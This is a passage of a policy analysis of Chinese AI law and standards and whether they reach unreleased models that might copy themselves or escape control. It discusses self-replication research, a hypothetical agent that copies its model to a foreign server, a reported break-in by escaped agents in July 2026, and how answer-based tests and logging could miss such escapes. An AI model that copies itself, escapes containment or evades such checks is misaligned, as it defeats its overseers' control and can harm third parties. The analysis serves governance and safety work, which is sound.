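Several rules can apply to the same product. For example, a public companion app with a synthetic voice would fall under the Interim Measures, the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures and the human-like interaction rules. If the app could influence public opinion, its provider would also have to file the algorithm.

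App stores do some of the enforcement. The deep synthesis provisions require them to check a service's assessment and filing, and the labelling measures require them to ask whether an app offers generative AI. Xie and Zhao (2023), in another Han Kun analysis, report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed in China, and referred them to the deep synthesis provisions. App store checks work well for products that need a store to reach their users, but they don't cover a model without a public product.

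### How far back the duties reach

Offering a service to the public triggers the rules, but some of the duties apply to work done long before launch. Article 7 of the Interim Measures covers pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and later training to improve the model. Article 8 covers data labelling done during research and development. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination from the design of the algorithm onwards.

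If a company trains five models in spring and opens one of them to the public in September, it must be able to explain where that model's training data came from and how its staff labelled examples. It does not have to do this for the other four, even if one of them is far more capable than the released model.

If an unreleased model wrote some of the training examples for a public service, the service's provider would be responsible for the quality and legality of those examples. But the Interim Measures would not require anyone to assess the model that wrote them.

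TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024, extended the duties to suppliers. A company that builds its service on another firm's foundation model (a general model that developers adapt for many uses) should choose one that the supplier has already filed with the authorities. A laboratory could therefore have a reason to file its model even if other companies run the apps.

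These duties are better suited to faults that remain in a model until launch than to accidents during development, because assessors examine development only afterwards, through records. If an assessor finds in August that the training data included stolen documents, the company can remove them and retrain the model. But if the model had copied itself to an outside server in April, an August assessment would come too late to contain it.

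### What the security assessment tests

Article 17 does not describe the tests, but according to SESEC, TC260's 2024 document gave companies a clear standard for the assessment. A company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for security and legal compliance must sign the report.

TC260 later developed the document into the recommended standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services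 such as medical information or automatic control.

Companies are expected to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, with two further banks of 500 questions each for testing when the model refuses to answer. The standard's reference methods include these checks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
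| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Generated content | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last check prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious model might otherwise avoid.

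These methods suit content that does limited harm each time. If a model gives a biased answer to one question in 20, the company can estimate the rate from a sample and reduce it with more training. The methods are inadequate for loss of control because a single failure might be enough to cause it. A model that passed 900 out of 1,000 tests for unauthorized self-copying would still have copied itself in the other 100.

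Another difficulty is that assessors look at a model's answers, while the replication researchers at Fudan University looked at what their systems did. A chatbot's model could refuse every question about how to copy an AI model and still copy itself when given the necessary tools. Adding self-replication as a 32nd risk would therefore achieve little unless assessors also watched what the model did in sealed test environments.

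### The 2024 warning about self-replication

In Section 4 of its 2024 document, TC260 tells service providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The original Chinese term for "modify itself", 自我改造, could include self-improvement. TC260 published this more than six months before version 1.0 of the framework, and two and a half years before the framework named recursive self-improvement in version 3.0.

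But the assessment did not cover these risks, because section 9 required assessors to examine every provision in chapters 5 to 8 and the warning was in chapter 4. A company could therefore file a complete report without considering whether its model could replicate itself. The assessment also left out chapter 4's warning about help with biological and chemical weapons.

The 2025 standard omits the sentence. Fudan University helped to draft both documents, and its researchers had published their first replication results in December 2024, four months before the standard came out, so the drafters probably knew of the risk. They may have thought that a standard for public chatbots was the wrong place for the sentence, or that a vague call for caution did not belong among provisions that an assessor could check.

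A few of the standard's remaining requirements could help with loss of control, though that is not their purpose. Companies must regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when it receives a certain input. These checks could expose a model that an attacker had tampered with, but not necessarily one that had learned to deceive its testers. Companies must also do a new assessment after an important update, and keep backups of their models so that the service can continue after a failure. Those backups would also allow the rollback that Framework 2.0 recommends.

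Section 5.5 comes closest to requiring containment. It requires companies to keep the computers or networks they use to train models separate from those they use to serve users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. If the separation held, a public chatbot that tried to alter its successor's training could not reach the files. The separation would not stop a research agent that writes training code, because that agent would already be inside the training environment.

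## Which binding rules reach a model that is never offered to the public?

Several binding Chinese rules apply even to a model that is never offered to the public. Organisations must put some AI research through ethics review. Laws on cybersecurity and data cover a laboratory's network and training data even if the laboratory has no outside users. In October 2026 two ministries also proposed controls on sending advanced models abroad. But none of these rules specifically requires a developer to test an internal model for self-replication, contain it, or report any attempt it makes to escape.

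### Ethics review of research

China's general measures on ethics review in science and technology have been in force on a trial basis since December 2023. They bind universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. They apply to research itself if it involves people or laboratory animals, or if it could pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on sensitive ethical questions.

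For seven kinds of project, the committee's approval is not enough and outside experts must review its opinion. Four come from biology and medicine, such as changing the genes of human embryos. The other three concern computing:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise society or steer public thinking
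- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies published draft ethics measures that apply only to AI. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the measures would require organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems to set up an ethics committee or outsource ethics reviews. Ten government bodies have since adopted a final version, also on a trial basis. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the notice, dated 20 March 2026, which calls for ethical requirements throughout AI research and development.

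A China Electronics News explanation of the final measures lists the same three categories for expert review and describes the procedure. The organisation's own committee, or a service centre the organisation hires, first reviews the project. The organisation then applies to its local authorities, or to a ministry if it belongs to the central government. An expert panel checks whether the committee's opinion is lawful and reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The committee makes the final decision based on that reply, and then generally reviews the project at least every six months.

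A company that trained a new model every two months could train three between six-monthly reviews. It must start a new review if the ethical risks change significantly, but its own staff would usually be the first to judge whether the risks had changed that much. This reliance on the developer is deliberate. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes self-review by institutions as the core of the system since 2023.

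An ethics review can cover loss of control, because it has to consider whether the technology is controllable. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists "controllability and trustworthiness" among its main subjects, alongside human well-being and fairness. A conscientious committee could ask whether an agent has internet access, who can stop it and how the company would find a copy of it, but a less careful one could read "controllable" as "reliable" and ask only about errors. Officials have so far drawn attention to other problems. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), on a regional trial that began in May, gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as its examples of ethical risk.

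The measures also carry less legal weight than the Interim Measures. The ten bodies issued them by notice, whereas ministries publish departmental rules by formal order. The measures therefore appear to be a "normative document" (规范性文件), which binds organisations but cannot create its own penalties. Penalties must come from higher law, chiefly the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. That law lets authorities order an organisation to correct unethical research, and end a project that used public money or brought in illegal income. In serious cases, they can also name the offender publicly and temporarily bar it from state-funded research. These penalties are likely to affect a private laboratory funded by investors less than a university.

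### Cybersecurity, data and incident reports

The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 tasks the state with supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for AI developers. The article does not mention loss of control.

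Older parts of the law are more relevant to a laboratory. They bind "network operators", a term that includes anyone who owns or manages a network, whether or not outsiders use it. Operators must protect their networks against intrusion and viruses, prepare emergency plans and keep network logs for at least six months. The drafters had hackers and technical faults in mind, but if an agent sent 100 gigabytes of model parameters to an unknown server, the company might discover it from these logs. The law does not, however, require anyone to look for such transfers.

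The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (both 2021) apply when an organisation handles data, whether or not it releases a model to the public. A company that trains a model on customers' messages needs a legal basis for using them, even if the model is only for internal use. The Data Security Law might also apply to a model that copies itself to an outside server, although neither law is about controlling AI. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, and a model's parameters plausibly fit this definition. If they do, the copying would be a leak of the company's data, which the company would have to contain and report to the authorities. This reading is unsettled, and it addresses the leak when the larger problem is that the copy might be running.

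The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report an incident that reaches a reporting threshold. Operators of critical infrastructure have less time. The thresholds depend on harms such as interrupted services, leaked personal information and financial loss. An agent could escape without causing any of these at first, so the company might not have to report the escape until the escaped copy did damage.

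According to AI Safety in China, TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. They do not mention loss of control, although they would have been a natural place to include it as a category. The guidelines are also non-binding and focus on service providers, so an internal laboratory would have two reasons not to follow them.

### The proposed export controls

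On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would be restricted. Exporters would need a licence for a restricted technology. The catalogue changes are still a draft, but a temporary requirement to register exports of all 40 in advance took effect immediately.

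ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the restrictions on large models in detail. They cover parameters, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture designs, and techniques for faster training and operation. A model comes under them if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
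- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety

The number of parameters matters most at present. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters and none that has reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that. Many Chinese models have very many parameters but use only a small share of them, called the active parameters, for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. One of the four models is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual naming convention has 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. It is already over the parameter limit, but it would need about 175 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations.

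Unlike the rules on public services, most of these conditions concern the model itself, so a company could have to treat an unreleased model as restricted because of its size alone. The top-ten condition is the exception, because a model that no outsider has tested is very unlikely to appear in a public ranking.

One item on the proposed list of banned exports bears directly on loss of control. Alex Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, summarises it as AI with high success rates at generating and executing malicious code, evading security systems, escaping sandboxes and self-replicating. This would bring self-replication into a binding Chinese rule, though perhaps not in the framework's sense. Xinhua calls the technology AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code (人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术), which suggests that the officials had computer viruses in mind. In that case, "self-replication"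 could refer to the virus copying itself, not the model that wrote it.

The Ministry of Commerce presents the controls partly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said they would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the wording of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the same statement is mainly about attackers who might get hold of the technology. Trade policy probably matters at least as much. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), consultant Ryan Etzcorn notes that the proposal targets industries in which China has a growing advantage.

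Export controls require a company to register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership. A company that only keeps its model in a data centre in China does not have to register under these rules, however dangerous the model is.

### One model kept inside a company

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou finishes training a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in January. Only the company's engineers can use it, and until June they have it write code and run experiments for its successor. In March, one of the agents doing this work copies the model to a rented server in another country. The company notices after two days and deletes the copy.

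None of the five sets of rules on public services applies, because the company has no public service.

The company must put the project through ethics review if the work poses ethical risks that the measures cover. It is unclear whether outside experts must also review it. The agents decide for themselves which experiments to run, which fits the category of "highly autonomous decision systems", but that category is limited to settings with risks to safety or health, and the obvious examples are self-driving cars and medical equipment. A laboratory from which a model might escape is arguably also such a setting, especially since 安全, the word for safety, also covers security. The project might also need expert review under the category for models that can steer public thinking. A general language model can write persuasive political text even if its engineers only ask it for code, and the measures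 refer to developing such a model, whether or not anyone offers it to the public. A cautious company would apply for expert review, though one in a hurry could find grounds to skip it.

The Cybersecurity Law requires the company to secure its network and keep the logs that might have revealed the transfer. The data laws cover whatever data the company used to train the model. The company might have to report the escape as a data breach if the model's parameters count as data. The four-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents is less likely to apply, because the copy did not interrupt any service or expose personal information.

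When the agent escaped, it took a restricted technology out of China, but this was probably not an "export". The State Council's regulations on technology trade define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, and the agent was doing none of these. If the engineers had sent the model to the company's own laboratory in Singapore, that might have counted as an export. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which might refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group.

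Framework 2.0 gives advice on testing and human control, and version 3.0 gives advice on restricting agents' permissions. This advice would have been more useful in March than any of these laws, but it is voluntary.

### The same model, released in different ways

If the company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download but runs no service, the Interim Measures probably do not apply to it. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that China's rules exempt both research and the open-sourcing of models, according to AI Safety in China. A firm that built a public chatbot on the published model would be the provider instead. Beijing may introduce graded rules for such models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

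Publishing the model also makes it available abroad, so the export controls would matter. For restricted models, the ministries promise an automatic licence for open-sourcing. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, which, according to ChinaTalk, gives companies a reason to release models before the rules become final.

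A developer could not send a model on the banned list abroad unless it was already public. The ban could therefore keep a developer from publishing a model that was very good at writing malicious code and escaping sandboxes, but the developer could still use it for research without any specific duty to contain it.

Selling access to other businesses is the least certain case. The Interim Measures cover companies that provide generative AI through a programmable interface, but only for services to the public. A bank whose staff use the model to summarise internal reports is not serving the public. If the bank puts the model into an app for customers, the bank is a provider and the model's developer may be one too. The developer could also be a "technical supporter" under the deep synthesis provisions. Xie, Ren and Zhou write that technical supporters must file their algorithms if the service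 can influence public opinion. For foreign customers, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposed export controls exclude access through programmable interfaces. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

A public chatbot brings in the service rules in full, but not for a stronger version that the company keeps for its own research.

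| Rule | Internal use only | Parameters published, no service | Access sold to businesses | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | No | Probably not | **Unsettled:** depends on whether the customers serve the public | Yes |
| Deep synthesis provisions | No | **Unsettled:** the publisher might count as a technical supporter | Yes, if a customer uses it for an online service | Yes |
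| Ethics review | Yes, if the research poses ethical risks; **unsettled** whether outside experts must review it | Same as for internal use | Same as for internal use | Yes; expert review likely, given the influence on opinion |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Cybersecurity Law, network duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and personal information laws | Yes, for the data used; **unsettled** whether an escaped copy is a data breach | Yes, for the data used | Yes, including customers' data | Yes, including users' data |
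| Incident reporting | Only above the threshold; an escape that disrupts nothing probably falls below it | Same as for internal use | Same, plus failures of the service | Same, plus failures of the service |
| Export controls (draft) | No, unless the model goes abroad | Automatic licence if restricted; not allowed if banned | No licence for online access; licence for installation abroad | No licence for online access |
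| Framework 2.0 (voluntary) | Testing, rollback and human control | The same before release, but the developer can't recall or switch off other people's copies | Testing, rollback, human control and logs | Testing, rollback, human control and logs |

The entries on export controls describe the catalogue as proposed. It is unsettled whether publishing a model's parameters already requires registration. Open-source terms do license the technology to users abroad, and companies must register such licensing.

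### Should research stay outside the service rules?

The *Science* article defends the exclusion as good for innovation. Its authors include the lead drafters of two unofficial proposals for a Chinese AI law, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who have an obvious interest in light rules. Their point about the burden on developers is still reasonable. Laboratories train many models that they never release, and most experiments fail. If engineers had to assemble thousands of test questions and wait for an official decision each time, they would run fewer experiments, and the public would be no safer, because it was never going to use those models.

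But this argument is against applying the current service rules to research. A narrower duty could apply only to the most capable models. If it used the proposed export threshold of 2 trillion parameters, it would have covered four known Chinese models since mid-2024, plus any that companies have kept private. The *Science* paper accepts something like this in principle, since it suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of extreme risks from the misuse of open-source ones.

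Supporters of the exclusion can also say that an unreleased model has no users to harm, which holds for most of what the Interim Measures regulate, such as false information. But a model that can act on other computers can harm people who don't use it. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not asked to use them. The copy of the Hangzhou company's model could likewise have attacked someone else's server during its two days abroad.

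The likelihood of this is disputed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, ranked loss of control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, the academy considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. That would be a fair reason to delay burdensome measures but a weaker reason to delay lighter ones, and the academy itself recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking also predates the July break-in.

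Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, led a team that built a prototype AI worm in June 2026 from freely available models. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), he recommends two measures that would apply before release: developers should keep new models disconnected from the internet until they understand the models' behaviour better, and governments should make reporting security incidents compulsory. Disconnecting a new model guards against an engineer releasing a worm by mistake as well as a model leaving on its own, so the law has reason to address more than criminals, even though Papernot stresses that a person launched his worm.

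It would hinder some of the agents' work, since they often need to download software or look up documentation. A company could meet part of this need with local copies of the most common tools.

A model that is never offered to the public is harder to inspect. An official can test a public app by typing in questions, but can't do this with a model in a private data centre, and the company may not want to admit that the model exists. Very large training runs are difficult to hide because they occupy so much hardware for so long. With 10,000 fast processors, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days. But using the finished model takes far fewer processors, so an inspector who counted hardware could easily miss a dozen agents developing its successor.

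A duty to report incidents would depend less on inspectors finding the model, although a company could still conceal an escape. Papernot says that outsiders currently learn only what AI developers choose to release. Legal penalties for concealment would give managers a reason to report an escape, and employees who disagreed with their managers could cite those penalties. The four-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents already relies on companies to report their own failures, so regulators would mainly have to add unauthorised self-copying to the list of reportable events, regardless of the damage done so far.

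The legal scholar Zhou Hui, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, would go much further. In a separate essay, summarised by AI Safety in China, he argues for a law that covers the whole life of an AI system, including design and training. As a later step, he would let the State Council suspend the development of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. The power to suspend would also be of little use by itself, because the State Council could not stop a dangerous project in a company's laboratory unless someone told it about the project.

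## How can the framework's recommendations become binding?

The framework's advice can gain legal force in two ways. Regulators can use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company has met an existing legal duty, or the state can write the advice into a mandatory standard or a rule. China has done this for labels on AI-generated content and for safety tests of public chatbots, although work on both began before the framework existed. It has not done so for self-replication or self-improvement. The closest project is a mandatory standard on AI agents, due at the end of 2027.

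### The usual steps

Framework 2.0 advises developers to test regularly for loss-of-control risk. If this advice became binding by the usual route, it would go through five steps:

1. TC260 lists a standard on such tests in a plan of future standards. Companies learn what is coming but have nothing to comply with yet.
2. A working group writes a practice guide or technical document, which TC260 can publish without approval from the national standards authorities.
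3. After public comment, the national authorities approve a recommended standard, which is still voluntary.
4. Regulators use the document or the standard when they examine filings or inspect companies. A company that fails the tests may then be unable to launch its service, even though no law mentions the tests.
5. The national authorities issue a mandatory standard, or a ministry puts the tests into a rule. Skipping them is now unlawful.

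A practice guide can quickly lead to a proposal for a national standard. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat published a draft practice guide on the security of household cameras. Within weeks a working group was discussing a proposal for a national standard based on it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). A recommended standard can later become mandatory. A June notice from the Standardization Administration of China, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), lists 29 planned mandatory standards, including one on fitting orthopaedic braces that will replace a recommended standard from 2024.

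Ministries can also act without TC260. The commerce and science ministries did so in October 2026, when they proposed export controls on advanced models.

### Two completed cases

The labelling rules and the basic security requirements for generative AI services have both gone from a TC260 document to a national standard.

| | Labels on AI-generated content | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
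|---|---|---|
| Binding duty already in force | Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
| TC260 document | Practice guide, August 2023 | Technical document, February 2024 |
| Draft national standard | September 2024 | May 2024 |
| Final national standard | February 2025, mandatory | April 2025, recommended |
| In effect | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Time from TC260 document to effect | About 24 months | About 20 months |

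The deep synthesis provisions already required labels but left the technical details open. TC260's practice guide suggested a format. In September 2024 the CAC published draft labelling measures together with a draft mandatory standard, and the final versions of both took effect together in September 2025. Making the standard mandatory was practical because a video platform can read a label in a file's metadata only if it recognises the format used by the company that generated the file. A voluntary format would have left many labels unreadable.

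The basic security requirements are still a recommended standard, but they affect companies more than this status suggests. TC260's February 2024 document set out the tests that providers were to carry out when they filed, as part of the security assessment in the Interim Measures. If a chatbot refuses 90% of the questions it should refuse, below the document's 95% threshold, its developer has broken no law, but officials have an obvious reason to delay the filing. The document therefore had practical force about 20 months before the national standard took effect.

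In both cases a binding duty came first, and TC260 then worked out what it meant in practice. The framework played little part in starting either process. Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, more than a year after the labelling guide and five days before the draft labelling measures, which suggests that work on labelling was already well under way. Sheehan and Singer, however, cite the labelling standards as a sign that China was turning version 1.0 into binding standards.

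A recommendation can also disappear along the way, as the 2024 document's warning about self-replication did when the national standard replaced it.

### The January 2025 plan of standards

In January 2025, TC260 published the AI Safety Standards System, a draft plan to implement version 1.0 of the framework. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter issue from the research group Concordia AI, the plan maps 24 existing and future standards. These include existing standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and future ones on loss of control, safety alignment, risk assessment and agent safety. A proposed "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" would address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

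The plan shows that TC260 considered loss of control a suitable subject for standards eight months before Framework 2.0 came out. It is weak evidence that such standards will follow, because listing a title does not commit anyone to a deadline or a particular test. As of late October 2026, there appears to be no final version of the plan and no national standard devoted to loss of control.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a parallel programme under its own AI standards committee. In March 2025 the committee published a draft guide that lists planned standards on interpretability, risk classification and the safety of agents. According to Concordia AI, the committee works on industry standards, which rank below national ones, but it meant to finish them in two to three years. That would be 2027 or 2028.

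TC260 has since gained more capacity for this work. In spring 2026 it set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens. At its first meeting it discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in development. Researchers at Zhou's laboratory had already tested whether agents copy themselves without instructions, and the group could draw on those tests if it decided to write a standard on self-replication.

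### The grading standard

On 25 September 2025, ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. SESEC gives its title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The standard would turn the framework's five risk levels into a method that regulators could use. It does not appear to be finished, since Version 3.0 still has its own appendix on grading principles a year after the call for drafters.

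A grade creates duties only when a law or regulator attaches them to it, as China already does in cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a graded protection scheme. A recommended standard explains how to place a system in one of five levels, and operators of systems at level 2 or above must file with the police. The standard is formally voluntary, but an operator can hardly meet the legal duty without it.

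A similar duty for AI could cover a research agent that is only used internally, since graded protection also applies to internal networks. Its effect would depend largely on how the drafters treated scale of use, because such an agent has few users.

### The emergency response guidelines

TC260's practice guide on responding to AI emergencies, dated 22 September 2025, advises companies to form response teams, hold drills, and monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters as well as system traffic. It also advises them to classify incidents, contain them (for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model), report significant ones to regulators, and review what went wrong.

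Much of this would help against an escaping model. For example, a team that had practised a shutdown would probably carry one out faster.

The severity grades fit loss of control less well. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines use four levels based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the social harm. The top level includes, for example, large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The escaped copy in the Hangzhou example might rank at the lowest level unless the company counted the model's parameters as important data.

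AI Safety in China still describes the guidelines as useful, because the teams and reporting channels could later be used for more extreme risks. TC260 could add loss of control as a type of incident without changing the rest of the procedure. The guidelines still appeared to be a practice guide in late October 2026, so using their reporting channel is voluntary except where a law requires a report.

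### Standards on agents

There are more standards on agents than on any other subject close to loss of control, though many of them deal with other problems. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that the authorities approved eight national documents on connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. These are mainly meant to let agents from different companies work together, and they cover topics including identity codes, how agents find each other and how they call tools. The GB/Z prefix marks them as non-binding technical guidance.

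TC260 has also worked on practice guides. On 1 July 2026 it issued guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). Four weeks later it opened a two-week consultation on security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). A proposed national standard on how agents handle data deals more directly with human control. SESEC reports that it would require tool calls to be checked as they happen and two people to verify some high-impact operations.

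The most important standard is the mandatory Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications, which the CAC proposed. According to SESEC, it covers design, research and development, distribution, deployment and maintenance. Its provisions include human intervention in high-risk operations, limits on system permissions, stored logs, the blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. Framework 2.0 recommended human control and circuit breakers in general terms, and the standard would make similar safeguards compulsory for the agents it covers.

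The Standardization Administration of China approved the agent standard project on 27 June 2026 and allowed 18 months for it, the longest period for any of the 29 standards in its notice. The drafters are China Mobile, a standards institute and CNCERT/CC, which organised the writing of Framework 2.0. If they keep to the schedule, they will finish in late December 2027. Companies had six months to prepare after the final labelling standard came out. If they get a similar period this time, the agent standard would take effect in mid-2028, almost three years after Framework 2.0.

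SESEC reports that some participants object to making it mandatory because they consider the technology immature and fear that early rules could hinder innovation. The definition of an agent is also still unclear. A broad definition might cover every laboratory experiment in which a model runs a few commands, which would require engineers to give thousands of short-lived programs their own logs and shutdown controls. A definition limited to assistants on phones and computers would exclude research agents. The drafters could avoid both problems by tying the stricter requirements to what an agent can access, such as outside networks or the code that trains the next model.

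| Document | Latest known status, late October 2026 | Legal force | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System | Draft of January 2025 | None | Lists planned standards on it |
| Guardrails guide | Proposed; drafting not confirmed | None | Direct |
| Risk-grading standard | In preparation since September 2025 | None yet; title suggests a recommended standard | Depends on how it weighs capability and scale |
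| Emergency response guidelines | Issued September 2025 | None | Not mentioned, but the procedures could help |
| Documents on connecting agents | Approved 2026 | None | Identities help to trace agents |
| Guidelines on deploying and using agents | Issued July 2026 | None | Concern deployment and use |
| Guide on interaction between agents | Consultation closed August 2026 | None | Indirect |
| Standard on agents' data processing | Proposed spring 2026 | None yet | Human checks on some operations |
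| Basic requirements for agent applications | In drafting; due December 2027 | Mandatory once in effect | Human intervention, blocking and shutdown |

### Does China turn guidance into binding standards quickly?

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States. The record supports them for risks that the CAC already regulated. Labeling of AI-generated content went from a practice guide to a mandatory standard in two years. For AI companions, the rule came first, within four months of its draft, and SESEC reports that a supporting mandatory standard should be approved in April 2027.

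The expectation is starting to come true for agents. By early April 2026, the CAC had proposed a mandatory standard for them, less than seven months after Framework 2.0 and before version 3.0 added an appendix on agents. The Standard quotes Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, as saying the proposal would be the first of its kind in the world.

The expectation has not yet come true for self-replication, self-improvement and unreleased models. Version 1.0 warned of self-replication in September 2024. More than two years later, China has neither a mandatory standard nor a published recommended standard on how developers should test for it. The basic security requirements took less time to go from a technical document to a national standard in effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because TC260 has not published a technical document on self-replication, so there is no equivalent starting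 date.

The lack of an underlying legal duty probably explains much of the difference. When TC260 wrote about labels and chatbot tests, companies already had a legal duty and needed to know how to fulfil it. No rule requires developers to prevent their models from copying themselves, so developers have less need for a standard and officials have no filing in which to apply one.

Another obstacle is that tests for loss of control are still unreliable. A mandatory test may be premature, since companies might treat a pass as proof of safety. This concern does not apply to measures that involve no test, such as keeping a new model off the internet or reporting an escape.

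Priorities also matter, because false content and emotional dependence already affect many users. If escapes became common in China, those priorities could change quickly, and the drafters could start from the January 2025 plan.

### Would a general AI law cover laboratories?

A statute could create the missing duty, but the legislature seems in no hurry to pass one. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. By March 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress was promising only to "strengthen legislative research", according to Concordia AI. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 plan called for better AI laws, regulations, standards and ethical norms. That call could be met by many small measures instead of one large law.

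An editor's note in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) says that China "intends to accelerate legislation" on AI governance, though that need not mean a general law. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* describes China regulating particular sectors first and passing a comprehensive law once conditions allow. Its priorities for the next three to five years include data, computing power and liability, as well as moving the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment into higher-level legislation, which would allow heavier penalties. The list does not mention loss of control.

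In a proposal quoted by Geopolitechs, supporters of a general AI law argue that each data law deals with only one element of AI and that local regulations rank too low to handle a technology used across regions. On the other side, Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Online that trying to write perfect rules for a young technology was "unrealistic and potentially stifling".

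Legal scholars have meanwhile written drafts of their own, including new ones that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026. An expert draft has no official standing unless the government or the legislature adopts it. But earlier drafts show that a law could easily cover development:

- A 2024 draft by a group of scholars puts duties on developers and users as well as providers. In the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, Article 7 requires all three to take technical and managerial measures to keep AI products and services safe, and makes them liable for "development, provisioning, and use activities".
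- Article 9 of the same draft, translated by CSET, requires developers and providers to assess safety risks and set up human supervision and audits.
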